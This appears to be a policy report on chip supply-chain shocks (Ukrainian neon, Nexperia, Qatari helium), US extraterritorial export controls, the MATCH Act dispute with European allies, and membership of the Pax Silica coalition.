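Neon makes up more than 95% of the laser gas in DUV machines. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified neon that steelworks had captured as a by-product. Both stopped work after Russia invaded in February 2022. Reuters estimated that the two companies had supplied 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon, based on their figures and data from the research firm Techcet.

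That estimate is plausible. By their own figures, the companies made a combined 25,000 to 35,000 cubic metres a month, or 300 to 420 million litres a year. World output for all uses was about 800 million litres in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). If world output was similar in 2021, Ukraine's share was 38% to 53%.

Estimates of chipmakers' neon stocks ranged from a few weeks to several months. Neon prices rose several-fold, but no major chipmaker reported a stoppage. The industry had been preparing since 2014, when Russia's seizure of Crimea also drove up prices. Laser makers had since reduced their machines' neon use, and ASML said it got less than 20% of its neon from Ukraine. Chinese producers increased their sales, and in October 2022 SK Hynix said it was getting about 40% of its neon from within South Korea. Demand for memory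 chips had also weakened by then.

The rare gas market recovered without Ukraine. Goodin writes that supplies from Russia and Ukraine were still limited in 2025, but companies had opened new plants elsewhere, mostly in Asia.

### Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, late 2025

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents. Its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged about 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe. Press estimates put the company's share of the market for such parts in cars at up to 40%, without defining that market.

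On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared losing technology and production to China. Four days later the Chinese government banned exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant. Other companies sold similar parts, but many carmakers had only a few weeks' stock and first had to find out which of their suppliers' components contained Nexperia chips.

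Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. It expected to lose about 110,000 vehicles and ¥150 billion (about $1 billion) in operating profit. If those vehicles account for the whole loss, a shortage of very cheap parts cost Honda about $9,000 per vehicle.

China began exempting civilian exports in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. These steps did not restore normal supply, because Nexperia's head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment and control. Honda had to close plants in Japan and China for several days around the New Year.

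### Qatari helium, 2026

Helium comes from natural gas. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers, to carry reactive chemicals and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, or 33%, and the United States produced 81 million.

S&P Global reported that QatarEnergy, the state gas company, stopped producing liquefied natural gas and its by-products on 2 March 2026 after Iranian attacks on its facilities. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, also stopped shipments of gas that Qatar had already produced. Later attacks caused damage that could take five years to repair. The head of QatarEnergy told El Dahan, Mills and Saba that this damage would reduce the country's helium output by 14%, which is about 5% of world supply.

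South Korea had bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to a Fitch report cited by Fortune (2026). Estimates for Taiwan conflict. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88% in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, while Firstpost says Taiwan bought about 30% of its helium from Qatar and 30% from the United States. The higher figure is more convincing because United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the United States supplied less than 4% of Taiwan's helium and similar gases in 2025. The newspaper puts the US share at nearly 60% in the first half of 2026.

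Gas suppliers thought Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months of helium in stock. SK Hynix said its inventory was sufficient, but Hutcheson writes in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* that both companies had reported limited inventory. Larger reserves lay in underground salt caverns. Petroni and Orru write in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that one in Texas, owned by the gas company Linde, can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet. If it was full when the war began, it held about 83 million cubic metres, or 16 months of Qatar's output.

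Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson could find no measurable effect on chip sales or production. In June TSMC expected no significant impact, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their operations were unaffected. TSMC made a record profit of NT$763.1 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). In November a chemistry professor said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

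Chipmakers did pay more. GlobalFoundries expected its profit margin to be about half a percentage point lower in each remaining quarter of 2026. Hutcheson attributes the drop to the cost of helium, but MarketBeat links it to Middle East supply costs in general, so helium probably accounts for only part of it. Polar Semiconductor, an American maker of power chips, has three helium suppliers, one of which began rationing.

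Chipmakers avoided worse disruption mainly because they could outbid other users for helium. An analyst at Moody's estimates that they use about a quarter of the world's supply. After the loss of Qatar's 33%, the remaining 67% could still meet all their needs. Other users would then have 42% of the original supply instead of 75%, a cut of 44%, unless stocks or new production filled part of the gap.

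Some other users faced cuts of about that size. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, and the scientists had to decide which machines to give up. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reported that in March the gas supplier Airgas had told another customer to expect at most half its usual amount. By October spot prices had tripled.

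Some other producing states did not help fill the gap. Russia limited its helium exports in April to protect its own supply, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, and China temporarily banned exports in July. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that the United States became the three countries' leading source of helium and similar gases. CBS News reports that American helium exports rose 70%. If that figure refers to volume, the increase would be 27 million cubic metres over a year, or about two-fifths of Qatar's former output, but if it refers to value, higher prices may account for much of the rise.

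The interruption had not ended by late November 2026. Qatar's LNG loadings had recovered to about half of their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026), though analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Insurance costs rise as Qatar's LNG exports recover* put exports at about 40%. Helium production depends on the same gas, so it should roughly follow LNG output, but these figures do not measure it directly.

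### Why cheap parts did more damage

| Input | Buyers' stocks | Spare supply elsewhere | Time to approve a substitute | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese chemicals | One to three months | Some, in Belgium and South Korea | Weeks to months | None reported |
| Malaysian packaging | Low after a long shortage | Very little | Often months | Hundreds of thousands of cars, partly for other reasons |
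| Ukrainian neon | Weeks to months | Growing, especially in China | Short | None reported |
| Nexperia's chips | Often a few weeks | Some, but different for each part | Weeks to months for each part | About 110,000 Honda vehicles, and some at other carmakers |
| Qatari helium | Probably months, plus caverns | American output, caverns and other users' gas | Short | None reported |

A chipmaker that switches helium suppliers has to check the purity of the new gas but does not have to redesign anything, and one large contract can supply an entire factory. Packaged chips are harder to replace because they come in thousands of types, and a carmaker that finds new sources for 99 of 100 missing parts still cannot finish the car.

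A small risk of shortage for each part therefore becomes a large risk for the whole product. Suppose a car needs 1,000 different parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being available in a given week. If shortages are independent, the chance of having every part is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real factories do better because they hold stocks and can sometimes add a missing part later, but they cannot do so for long.

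The lost-output formula given earlier would have given too high a loss for helium and too low a loss for Malaysia. For helium, a 33% gap lasting nine months, with stocks to cover five of them, implies a loss of 1.3 months of chip production, but chipmakers reported no loss. For Malaysia, even if all plants had worked at 60% for three months and nobody had any stocks, the formula would give a loss of about five days of world packaging. Toyota alone cut the equivalent of 12 days of its own production in September. The formula does not account for a buyer's ability to outbid others or for the damage further down the chain when one particular part is missing.

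A coalition should therefore be careful with the vacuum valves and pumps from Switzerland and Britain. Buyers have to test each type for its particular job, so an emergency cutoff of these parts may resemble the Nexperia chip case more than the helium one. The same is true of the small power chips in AI servers.

### Untested dependencies

None of these interruptions cut off a machine that only one company can make. Chipmakers survived the loss of helium by using helium stored in caverns, buying from other producers and outbidding hospitals and laboratories. If ASML lost Zeiss's EUV optics, it would have none of these options, because Zeiss is the only supplier, ASML is its only customer for them, and Zeiss is already short of capacity. Any input used only in advanced chips would pose the same problem.

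The cases are also poor evidence about deliberate pressure. An epidemic closed the Malaysian plants, and neither Ukraine nor Qatar chose to stop selling. A government that wanted to cause harm might wait until stocks were low and try to block substitutes. Japan restricted its chemicals when memory chips were plentiful, and it kept approving some exports. The same controls during the AI boom of 2026 might have cost Samsung and SK Hynix much more.

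Company statements probably understate the losses, because chipmakers do not want to alarm investors or tell suppliers how badly they need a gas. They could hide a slower production line or a delayed product more easily than a complete stoppage at a large factory.

### How well the six questions would have predicted the outcomes

Question 3, on replacement time and stocks, would have given the best warning. It correctly separates the gases, which buyers could replace without redesigning anything, from the car chips, which they had to test one type at a time. But the answer varies by company and part. Toyota and its competitors bought many of the same kinds of chips but ran short at different times.

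Of the two measures in question 2, market share was a bad guide to the effects of a cutoff. Ukraine's share of neon was several times Malaysia's share of packaging, and Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's photoresist imports. Spare capacity was much more useful, if it includes supplies that chipmakers can outbid other industries for.

Question 1 does not distinguish the cases, because the affected buyers needed all five inputs, but it is still worth asking early. South Korea began investigating its supplies of 14 materials and types of equipment only after the war with Iran started. One concern was bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits. South Korea got 90% of its bromine imports from Israel, according to Tom's Hardware.

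Question 4, on legal control, would have been most helpful with Nexperia. The Dutch government had authority over the head office, the Chinese government had authority over the packaging plant, and either could disrupt production. The question would also have helped identify the Belgian photoresist plant as a way around Japan's licences. It would have been little help with an epidemic or a missile attack.

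Predictions of how suppliers would behave (question 5) would probably have been wrong in several cases. Japan restricted the chemicals even though it and South Korea are both American allies. Russia and China could have profited from selling more helium at high prices but kept it at home. A coalition should therefore treat the low risks given above that friendly states will withhold supplies as uncertain, and should not assume that an outside supplier will fill a shortage whenever doing so is profitable.

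Helium is the clearest case for question 6. Qatar signed Pax Silica in January 2026, less than two months before its exports stopped, but its membership could not keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Chipmakers relied instead on protections that work whatever the cause of a shortage: contracts with several suppliers, stored gas, and recycling, which recovers 80% to 90% of the helium TSMC uses.

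## Controlling a supplier without its government

Companies can protect their own supply without government help, as they did with helium. Denying goods to a rival is harder to arrange privately, because someone has to be able to punish a supplier that sells to the rival. A coalition can still block those sales without admitting the supplier's government, by one of four methods.

| Method | What it secures | Who enforces it | How it fails |
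|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or shareholding | Deliveries to the buyer, and early warning of problems | Courts, and the buyer's votes as a shareholder | An export ban overrides it |
| Agreement with the supplier's government | Refusal of licences to a rival, sometimes also supply | The supplier's government | That government applies it narrowly or drops it |
| Licence on the finished product | Control over where a nested input ends up | The member where a company assembles the product | It misses goods the supplier sells directly |
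| Export law that applies abroad | Denial of listed goods to a rival | Usually the United States | The supplier avoids American technology, or its government resists |

### Contracts, agreements and licences

ASML's arrangement with Zeiss combines a contract with a shareholding and a loan, which helps ASML get parts and learn early about production problems. But a contract normally excuses a supplier whose government forbids delivery. Even if a court found a breach, it would usually award money, which would be little help to ASML because no one else makes the mirrors it needs.

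Private contracts are also a weak way to keep goods from a rival. A coalition could pay a toolmaker to give up its Chinese customers, but if China retaliated, the toolmaker could not say that a government had forced the decision.

An agreement with the supplier's government puts the restriction into law. Japan and the Netherlands accepted limits on their own tool exports in 2023, although American rules already covered many of those tools. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish state-funded research institute OSW, explains that Washington still wanted their help because Chinese companies with Dutch and Japanese lithography machines might have narrowed the technological gap within several years.

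The weakness of such agreements is that each partner decides how strictly to apply them. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls*, an analysis in the technology-policy newsletter ChinaTalk, Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, although American toolmakers may not.

For a nested input, the coalition may need the cooperation of only the government of the country where a company assembles the final product. When the Dutch government licenses the export of an EUV machine, it also decides where the mirrors that Zeiss makes for it in Germany go. This method does not cover the mask tools that Zeiss sells directly, and it cannot force Zeiss to deliver anything. A member that supplies a part can also set conditions. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, so Washington can block the export of one intended for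 a particular customer's machine.

### How American law reaches a foreign tool

Two American rules apply export controls to goods made abroad, and people often confuse them. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a $5 million deposition tool, and a Chinese chipmaker orders it.

The minimum-content rule, also called the *de minimis* rule, depends on how much of the tool's value comes from controlled American parts and software. For goods going to China, the threshold is usually 25%. If a $5 million tool contains $600,000 of such parts, the share is 12%, and the company does not need an American licence under this rule.

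The foreign direct product rule depends on American technology instead. In its basic form, it covers goods that are the direct product of controlled American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. In December 2024 the United States added a version for chipmaking tools. It can cover a listed type of tool that contains even one chip made with American equipment. Since American toolmakers supply almost every chip factory, nearly all modern tools contain such a chip.

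The December 2024 version of the rule applies to sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, so the company could sell its tool to Japan without an American licence. Other versions cover sales to particular companies on the American trade blacklist, and can include simpler tools that other Chinese buyers may still import.

If the rule applies, the company must ask for a licence from the US Commerce Department, which usually refuses one for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. If the company ships the tool without a licence, the United States can fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

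If the company built the tool in Germany instead, the German government would decide whether it could go to China. The United States exempted Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries from the December 2024 rule because it expected them to apply similar controls themselves.

| | Minimum-content rule | Foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | Value of controlled American parts and software | American technology behind the tool or a chip inside it |
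| Result for the Singaporean tool | Not covered, at 12% | Covered |
| How a company could avoid it | Replace some American parts | Replace American technology, even in the chips it buys |

The last row matters for companies such as SÜSS MicroTec, which has been looking for alternatives to its American suppliers. Replacing them can bring a tool below a content threshold, but it helps little against a rule that a single chip in the tool can trigger. Chip designs are no easier to free from American law, as Arm found with Huawei and Alibaba.

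ASML has dealt with the content threshold twice. During Donald Trump's first term, one of its EUV machines was due to go to a Chinese customer but had too little American content for Washington to block the sale. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, says American officials persuaded the Dutch government to let the export licence lapse. The newsletter is partisan, but Reuters reported much the same in January 2020.

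In October 2023 the United States lowered the threshold in its minimum-content rule to zero for a type of immersion machine that Dutch law did not yet cover. Germann and colleagues mistakenly call this an expansion of the foreign direct product rule. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own controls to the two ASML models concerned and took over their licensing. The United States had used its own law to restrict the machines until the Dutch government was ready to do so.

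### Why a sales ban cannot guarantee a delivery

Both American rules make certain sales illegal without a licence, so a company that sells nothing breaks neither of them. The United States can therefore use them to stop a Singaporean toolmaker from supplying a Chinese factory, but not to make it supply an American one.

Governments have other laws to compel deliveries, but these apply mostly within their own borders. The US Defense Production Act allows the president to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, but an American order would not bind Zeiss's plant in Oberkochen, Germany. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission to impose priority orders in a crisis, mainly on factories that have accepted a special legal status or public money.

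Washington could threaten to withhold American parts from a foreign company that refused to deliver. The threat is most convincing against suppliers the coalition could replace, which are the ones it needs least. If the United States cut Zeiss off from American components, Zeiss might produce fewer mirrors, which would also hurt American chipmakers waiting for ASML's machines. A coalition that needs a sole supplier's goods will usually do better to pay for new capacity in advance and sign a long-term contract.

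### How three German companies responded

Germann and colleagues studied whether companies that depend on American technology obey American chip controls before the law requires it. They started with the eleven German firms on CSET's list, eight of which make production or testing equipment: Bruker, FOCUS, Heidelberg Instruments, PVA TePla, Raith, SÜSS MicroTec, Vistec and Zeiss. The other three supply design software (Siemens), wafers (Siltronic) and materials (Merck).

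The case studies cover Merck, Siemens and SÜSS, chosen because they are listed companies with enough public data and differ in size and place in the supply chain. Each study measures the company's dependence on the United States by its sites and assets there, its American suppliers and customers, and the American origins of its technology.

| | Merck | Siemens | SÜSS MicroTec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | €65 billion | €142 billion | €0.9 billion |
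| Assets in the United States | 64% of long-term assets | 43% of long-term assets | 15% of invested capital |
| Main American connection | Plants, and two companies bought in 2019 | Chip-design software from Mentor Graphics | Components and a research agreement |
| Sales in China | 13% | 12% | About a third |
| Response to controls | More production and sourcing in China | Kept two distributors until Washington blacklisted them | Expansion in Taiwan, fewer American suppliers |

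When the press reported in 2022 that Siemens's Chinese distributors had military ties, the company said that American and European sanctions did not cover the software and that it had not known about the ties. An American official replied that the rules against supplying missile programmes covered every American product, even a pencil, and that ignorance was no excuse. Siemens was also trying to buy Zona Technology, an Arizona company whose software had reportedly reached a Chinese institute involved in hypersonic missiles, but had not completed the purchase when the study appeared in 2024.

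In 2020, before the toughest controls, SÜSS closed its California site and moved production of one type of lithography scanner to Taiwan, citing weak demand.

Trade figures do not explain why German firms resisted more than others. In 2022 Germany sent about 26% of its exports of chipmaking equipment and related materials to China, compared with 29% for Japan and 51% for South Korea. The explanation mentioned earlier is therefore based on the three firms' ties, through Infineon, to carmakers that China could punish.

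Chinese law adds to this pressure by letting Beijing seize the assets of companies that support foreign restrictions against China. A German chamber of commerce has advised exporters to show that American regulators forced them to comply. Companies that wait for an order may therefore be protecting themselves, and some may prefer a clear American ban to a request for voluntary restraint.

### What the German cases can show

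The three cases are good evidence that a company with large American interests may still keep its Chinese business until it is ordered to stop, but weaker evidence that the car industry is the reason. All three supply Infineon, so the study has no German company without that connection to compare them with. Japanese carmakers also sell many vehicles in China, yet Germann and colleagues count Japan's toolmakers among the companies that cooperated. The difference may be that Japan had agreed to controls with the United States and Germany had not.

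SÜSS fits the argument least well. It earns about a third of its revenue in China, which is reason enough to resist. It also buys only 6% of its supplies in North America, so it is hard to call the company highly dependent on American technology. The study does not establish how Zeiss and Trumpf would behave. They are the German suppliers a coalition needs most, but they are not publicly traded, and they sell their EUV parts to a single Dutch customer.

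Events since 2024 support some of the findings. In May 2025 the US government told Siemens and its American competitors that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. Siemens again obeyed a direct order, restricting its Chinese customers' access until the US government withdrew the requirement in July. The Nexperia dispute later that year showed that China can hurt carmakers over a chip company, although it was responding to a Dutch decision.

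SÜSS's expansion in Taiwan now looks less useful as a way around the controls. The United States did not exempt Taiwan from the December 2024 rule, so any listed tool that SÜSS builds there for China could need an American licence. The same tool made in Germany would need only German permission.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would make allies adopt American controls or face American rules on their own companies. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties did so on 13 April.

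The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers all immersion lithography machines, whatever their precision. It also covers certain etching and deposition tools, including those that make the copper-filled holes in high-bandwidth memory. Officials would extend the controls to any tool or component that China and other "countries of concern" cannot mass-produce to the market leader's standard.

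The bill would stop sales of these tools to nearly all of China, but would exempt existing plants whose owners are based outside the countries of concern. Stricter rules would apply to factories that make advanced chips and to five named companies: Huawei, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. These rules would also cover every Chinese toolmaker and many partners and affiliates of these companies.

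Servicing is the largest addition to existing Dutch and Japanese controls. The bill defines it to include repairs, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. Under the original text, companies would need a licence to do any of this at a restricted factory, and officials would refuse to grant one.

American diplomats would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt the same controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the United States would have to restrict the tools itself. If an ally later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own restrictions on that ally's exports, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

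The bill defines an allied supplier as any country that makes covered equipment, including components, and is not a country of concern. The definition could therefore cover Germany, Austria, Israel and Singapore as well as the Netherlands and Japan. The committee's revised version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), suggests "optics, and lasers" as components for officials to review.

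### Amendments and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The revision gives allies more time and replaces the fixed refusal of export licences with a presumption of refusal, which allows exceptions. It no longer names immersion machines but still appears to cover them through an American classification number. It also bars officials from using the extension to accept allied controls that are weaker in practice.

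The Senate sponsors tried to attach their version to the annual defence bill. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that this version has an extra condition, under which the Commerce Department would have to act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security.

| Version | Time for allies | Possible extension | Servicing restricted factories |
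|---|---|---|---|
| House, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, refusal as policy |
| House committee, 22 April | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required |
| Senate defence amendment | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, refusal as policy |
| Compromise reported in December | Text not yet published | Text not yet published | American permission required |

By early December, the bill had cleared its last obstacle in the talks between the House and Senate. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision so that companies such as ASML would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban.

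Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months to comply, which fits both the House committee's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension.

### The dispute with Europe

The Netherlands had been lobbying against the bill since at least June, when its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met members of Congress and the US commerce secretary in Washington. TaiwanPlus' *Netherlands Pushes Back on US China Chip Curbs* reports that Sjoerdsma warned the bill could give Washington control over Dutch security decisions. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, but membership had evidently not settled how far the country would restrict its exports.

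Other European governments took the Dutch side at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden as supporters. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in showing the allies divided, but The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*, based on AFP reporting, also describes broad support for the Dutch position.

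Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would respond if the law harmed European companies. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*.

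Zeiss warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt chip supply chains. Zeiss has a direct interest, because its lenses are in the immersion machines that ASML sells to China. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. The warning about supply is more convincing for older chips than for AI accelerators. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and would struggle to expand that production without new machines.

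The bill's supporters answer that gaps in allied controls let China buy what American companies may not sell. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington lobbying group, calls this the "allied gap". A congressional investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Controls therefore left a large trade untouched, but the figures include American companies, so they do not show how much of the increase came from allies taking over American sales.

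Šefčovič said European controls worked and there was no leakage. He and the bill's supporters may both be right about the facts, because ASML's sales to China were largely legal. They disagree about which sales the law should allow and who should decide.

### Whether pressure on allies would work

ChinaTalk doubts some experts' prediction that China's advanced tools would become unusable within a year without foreign servicing. Many of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese employees or subcontractors, and Chinese factories could hire these engineers if the foreign companies withdrew. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography machines, though China has a maker of lasers for DUV machines and an unofficial market in parts. The new permission requirement may weaken the effect further, depending on how often Washington grants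 permission.

China has also prepared by buying DUV machines. Its factories have at least 340 by one estimate, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, which means they have added nearly 60 a year. At that rate, they would add almost 40 more during a 240-day negotiation, an increase of about 11%, and the deadline gives them a reason to buy faster. The bill directs officials to take steps against stockpiling before they extend the deadline, but the controls would still take effect after years of heavy buying.

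ASML's finance chief argues that a ban would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. Under the present controls, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. The bill would probably add to this existing trend. How much that matters depends on the tool, because Chinese companies are much closer to the leaders in etching and deposition than in lithography.

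US critics also fear that fixed terms would make negotiation harder. The newsletter amuse on X imagines the Netherlands offering to stop servicing the best machines at a few important plants at once, in return for continued sales to older factories. A president might want that deal but be unable to accept it under the bill. The history of Dutch controls partly supports both sides. Washington and The Hague resolved the dispute over two immersion models in about a year without a deadline, but they left the servicing gap open for much longer.

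The EU could try to forbid European companies to comply. Its 1996 blocking statute already does this for certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but its record is discouraging. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total left the country anyway because it could not risk losing access to American finance. ASML would face a similar choice, since it makes essential parts in California and sells machines to American chipmakers.

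ASML's importance also limits what Washington can do to it. Cutting the company off from American technology would delay new Intel and Micron factories and TSMC's plants in Arizona. Fines are a more believable threat, and the Dutch government hopes to avoid even those. Sjoerdsma has said he would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law if Congress passed it.

Washington would do itself less harm by punishing a smaller supplier, such as an Austrian or Singaporean toolmaker, than a larger one if the coalition could buy the same product elsewhere. Under the MATCH Act, a denial coalition would therefore need to offer the smaller supplier's government less to join. But American officials would still need local customs officers and police to find out where the tools went. A government that resented the law could obey its own export rules and do little to help enforce America's.

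## Which of these states real coalitions admitted

The MATCH Act would apply American rules to allies that did not adopt matching ones. Washington has also sought allies' cooperation by agreement. In 2023 it reached an understanding on chipmaking tools with only Japan and the Netherlands, and both then tightened their export rules. Since December 2025 it has brought about 25 governments into Pax Silica, whose declarations do not require any member to change its laws.

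### Three toolmaking states

In October 2022 the United States restricted American companies' sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, and it wanted Japan and the Netherlands to follow. In late January 2023 officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington. They never published it, so outsiders know its terms mainly from the export controls that followed. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for certain immersion lithography and deposition machines in September. Neither government named China as the target.

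A coalition of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands was enough because their firms made nearly all the machines it restricted. Dutch and Japanese firms sold almost all lithography machines, and American and Japanese firms sold most dry etching tools. Chinese companies made most of the other etching tools, so no fourth exporter was large enough to take over the lost sales. The coalition did not need Germany to join, although German mirrors went into the lithography machines, because the Dutch government already controlled where the finished machines went through export licences.

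The three governments took a long time to act together, and a larger group would probably have taken longer. Eleven months passed between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and Chinese factories used that time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 46% in the third quarter of 2023. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders for less advanced machines, so the delay explains only part of the rise.

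Because Germany was absent, the coalition's controls did not cover the tools that German companies sell directly, such as Raith's electron-beam machines. South Korea had more at stake in China, which bought about half of South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment and related materials. Samsung and SK Hynix also ran large memory factories there that needed new tools.

The United States soon wanted more than the original understanding covered. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were asking the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some machines already in China, and Japan to restrict exports of chemicals such as photoresist. They also wanted Germany and South Korea to join the arrangement. Neither country publicly joined, but the United States got part of what it wanted. Germany placed some chipmaking equipment under national export controls in 2024. That December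 the United States applied its foreign direct product rule to South Korean tools and to high-bandwidth memory, a market South Korean companies dominate.

The number of states a denial coalition needs therefore depends on its list of goods. Three states could block the supply of most new machines, but blocking spare parts, chemicals and memory as well required more governments to cooperate or the United States to apply its law more widely.

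### Who signed Pax Silica, and when

Pax Silica began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, and accounts differ on who signed its declaration there. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, credited to the US State Department, lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the signatories, and the Elcano Royal Institute counts both as founders. But KBS World, South Korea's international public broadcaster, reported that both attended without signing. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) omits Britain from its list of original signatories.

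The State Department's next announcement resolves most of the disagreement. When Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, the department named Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as the existing signatories alongside the United States, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. MeriTalk calls Qatar the eighth signatory. It would have been the tenth if the Netherlands and the UAE had signed in December. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the same seven founders.

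The UAE had joined by the time India signed on 20 February. The largest expansion came with a second summit on 25 June. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined then, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The total number of new members that week is uncertain. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the State Department's list of 26 June showed ten new countries.

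By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF. A lawyers' guide from September, Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, counts 24 on the State Department's website. The difference may be whether the EU is counted alongside its member states. The figure of about 35 in some reports refers to a separate statement on AI policy, whose signatories favour growth over strict regulation.

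Taiwan takes part without having signed the declaration, probably because the United States does not formally recognise it as a state. Instead, the offices that stand in for embassies between Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration and both sides promised to cooperate.

| Government | Signed | Main contribution to AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 December 2025 | Chip design, tools |
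| Japan | 12 December 2025 | Tools, wafers, photoresists |
| South Korea | 12 December 2025 | High-bandwidth memory |
| Britain | 12 December 2025 | Processor designs, vacuum pumps |
| Israel | 12 December 2025 | Network chip design, inspection tools |
| Singapore | 12 December 2025 | Toolmaking; memory packaging from 2027 |
| Australia | 12 December 2025 | Minerals |
| Qatar | 12 January 2026 | Helium, energy, investment |
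| UAE | By 20 February 2026 | Energy, investment |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Engineers, a large market |
| Netherlands | June 2026 | Lithography machines |
| Germany | June 2026 | Mirrors and lasers for those machines |
| Taiwan | Not signed, but endorsed | Manufacturing and advanced packaging |
| Malaysia | Not signed | Packaging and testing |

### What the signatories promise

The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration pledge to keep supplies to the AI industry stable, to reduce dependencies that others could use to coerce them, and to protect private investment from dumping and overproduction. KBS World's summary also mentions closer cooperation on software, data infrastructure, chips and the refining of minerals.

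None of this binds them as a treaty would. Mondaq describes the declaration as an expression of serious intent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted in March that it came with no licensing requirements. Hindustan Times' *An explainer on Pax Silica, which gets India and boxes out China* goes much further and says the group coordinates export controls and draws a "silicon curtain" around China. The published undertakings do not require any member to refuse a sale, though the explainer may describe what some American officials hope for.

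A government can act on a promise that no court could enforce. The 2023 understanding was also not a treaty, as far as outsiders know, but Japan and the Netherlands still changed their rules. In that case, the three governments had agreed on particular machines to restrict. Pax Silica includes no such agreement, so a member could sell any chipmaking tool to China and still plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

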